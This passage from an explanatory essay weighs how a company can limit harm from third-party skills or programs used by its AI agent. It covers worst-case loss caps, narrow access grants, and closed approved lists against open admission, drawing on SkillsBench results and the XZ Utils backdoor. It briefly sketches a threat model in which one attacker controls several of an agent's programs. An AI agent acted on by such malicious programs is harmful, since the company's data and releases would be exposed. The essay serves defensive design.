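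The average is misleading because it offsets the losses of companies that fail against the gains of those that don't. An insurer that covers thousands of companies can rely on the average, but a single company that closes can't make up the loss later. The average is also misleading for harm that money can't undo, such as the release of people's medical records.

A safer method is to set a limit on the worst loss first, then compare averages only among the grants that stay within it. The limit has to cover all the programs together, because one attacker may control several. If the company can't withstand a loss of more than 5,000, it should reject the wide grant, whatever its average. It might still get most of the extra benefit at less risk by letting the summariser prepare a release but requiring an employee to publish it. This could keep the benefit near 40 and reduce the possible loss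 to a few hundred.

### A closed list or open admission

The strictest common arrangement is a closed list, where the agent can use only programs that someone at the company has approved. Under open admission, the agent can use any program that passes vetting.

The measurements support a closed list more than one might expect. In SkillsBench, skills chosen by people for the task raised pass rates by 16.6 points, while an agent searching a large library on its own gained 3 points or less. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points in SkillsBench, but tasks with four or more gained 10. In SkillsVote's tests, showing an agent everything in its library could do more harm than good. If most of the benefit comes from a few good programs, the company can have people read all of them. It can also test them together, update them deliberately, and know exactly what to remove after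 an incident.

The main argument for open admission is that nobody can predict every need. The largest gains in SkillsBench came from specialised knowledge, such as the flood-risk method or the format of US investment funds' filings. A software company's list for its own engineers would probably contain neither. Newcomers also have little chance of getting on a closed list, and the list's owner may favour its own products or take months to consider a request. If approval is too slow, employees may bypass the gate and install what they need without telling anyone.

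A closed list can also create false confidence. XZ Utils would have been on almost any list of approved software in early 2024. If many companies use the same list, a mistake in it affects all of them at once.

The decision example suggests using both, depending on how much access a program is granted. A stranger's program that can only read one directory and return ten numbers can do little damage, so the gate can admit it after automatic checks. A program that needs the release credential should be on a list that people maintain, with a named employee responsible for each entry. The company's agent could search public registries for candidates and try them with narrow grants, and the useful ones could then be put forward for the list. Under this arrangement, the gate would admit the log summariser on its first day, with very little access.
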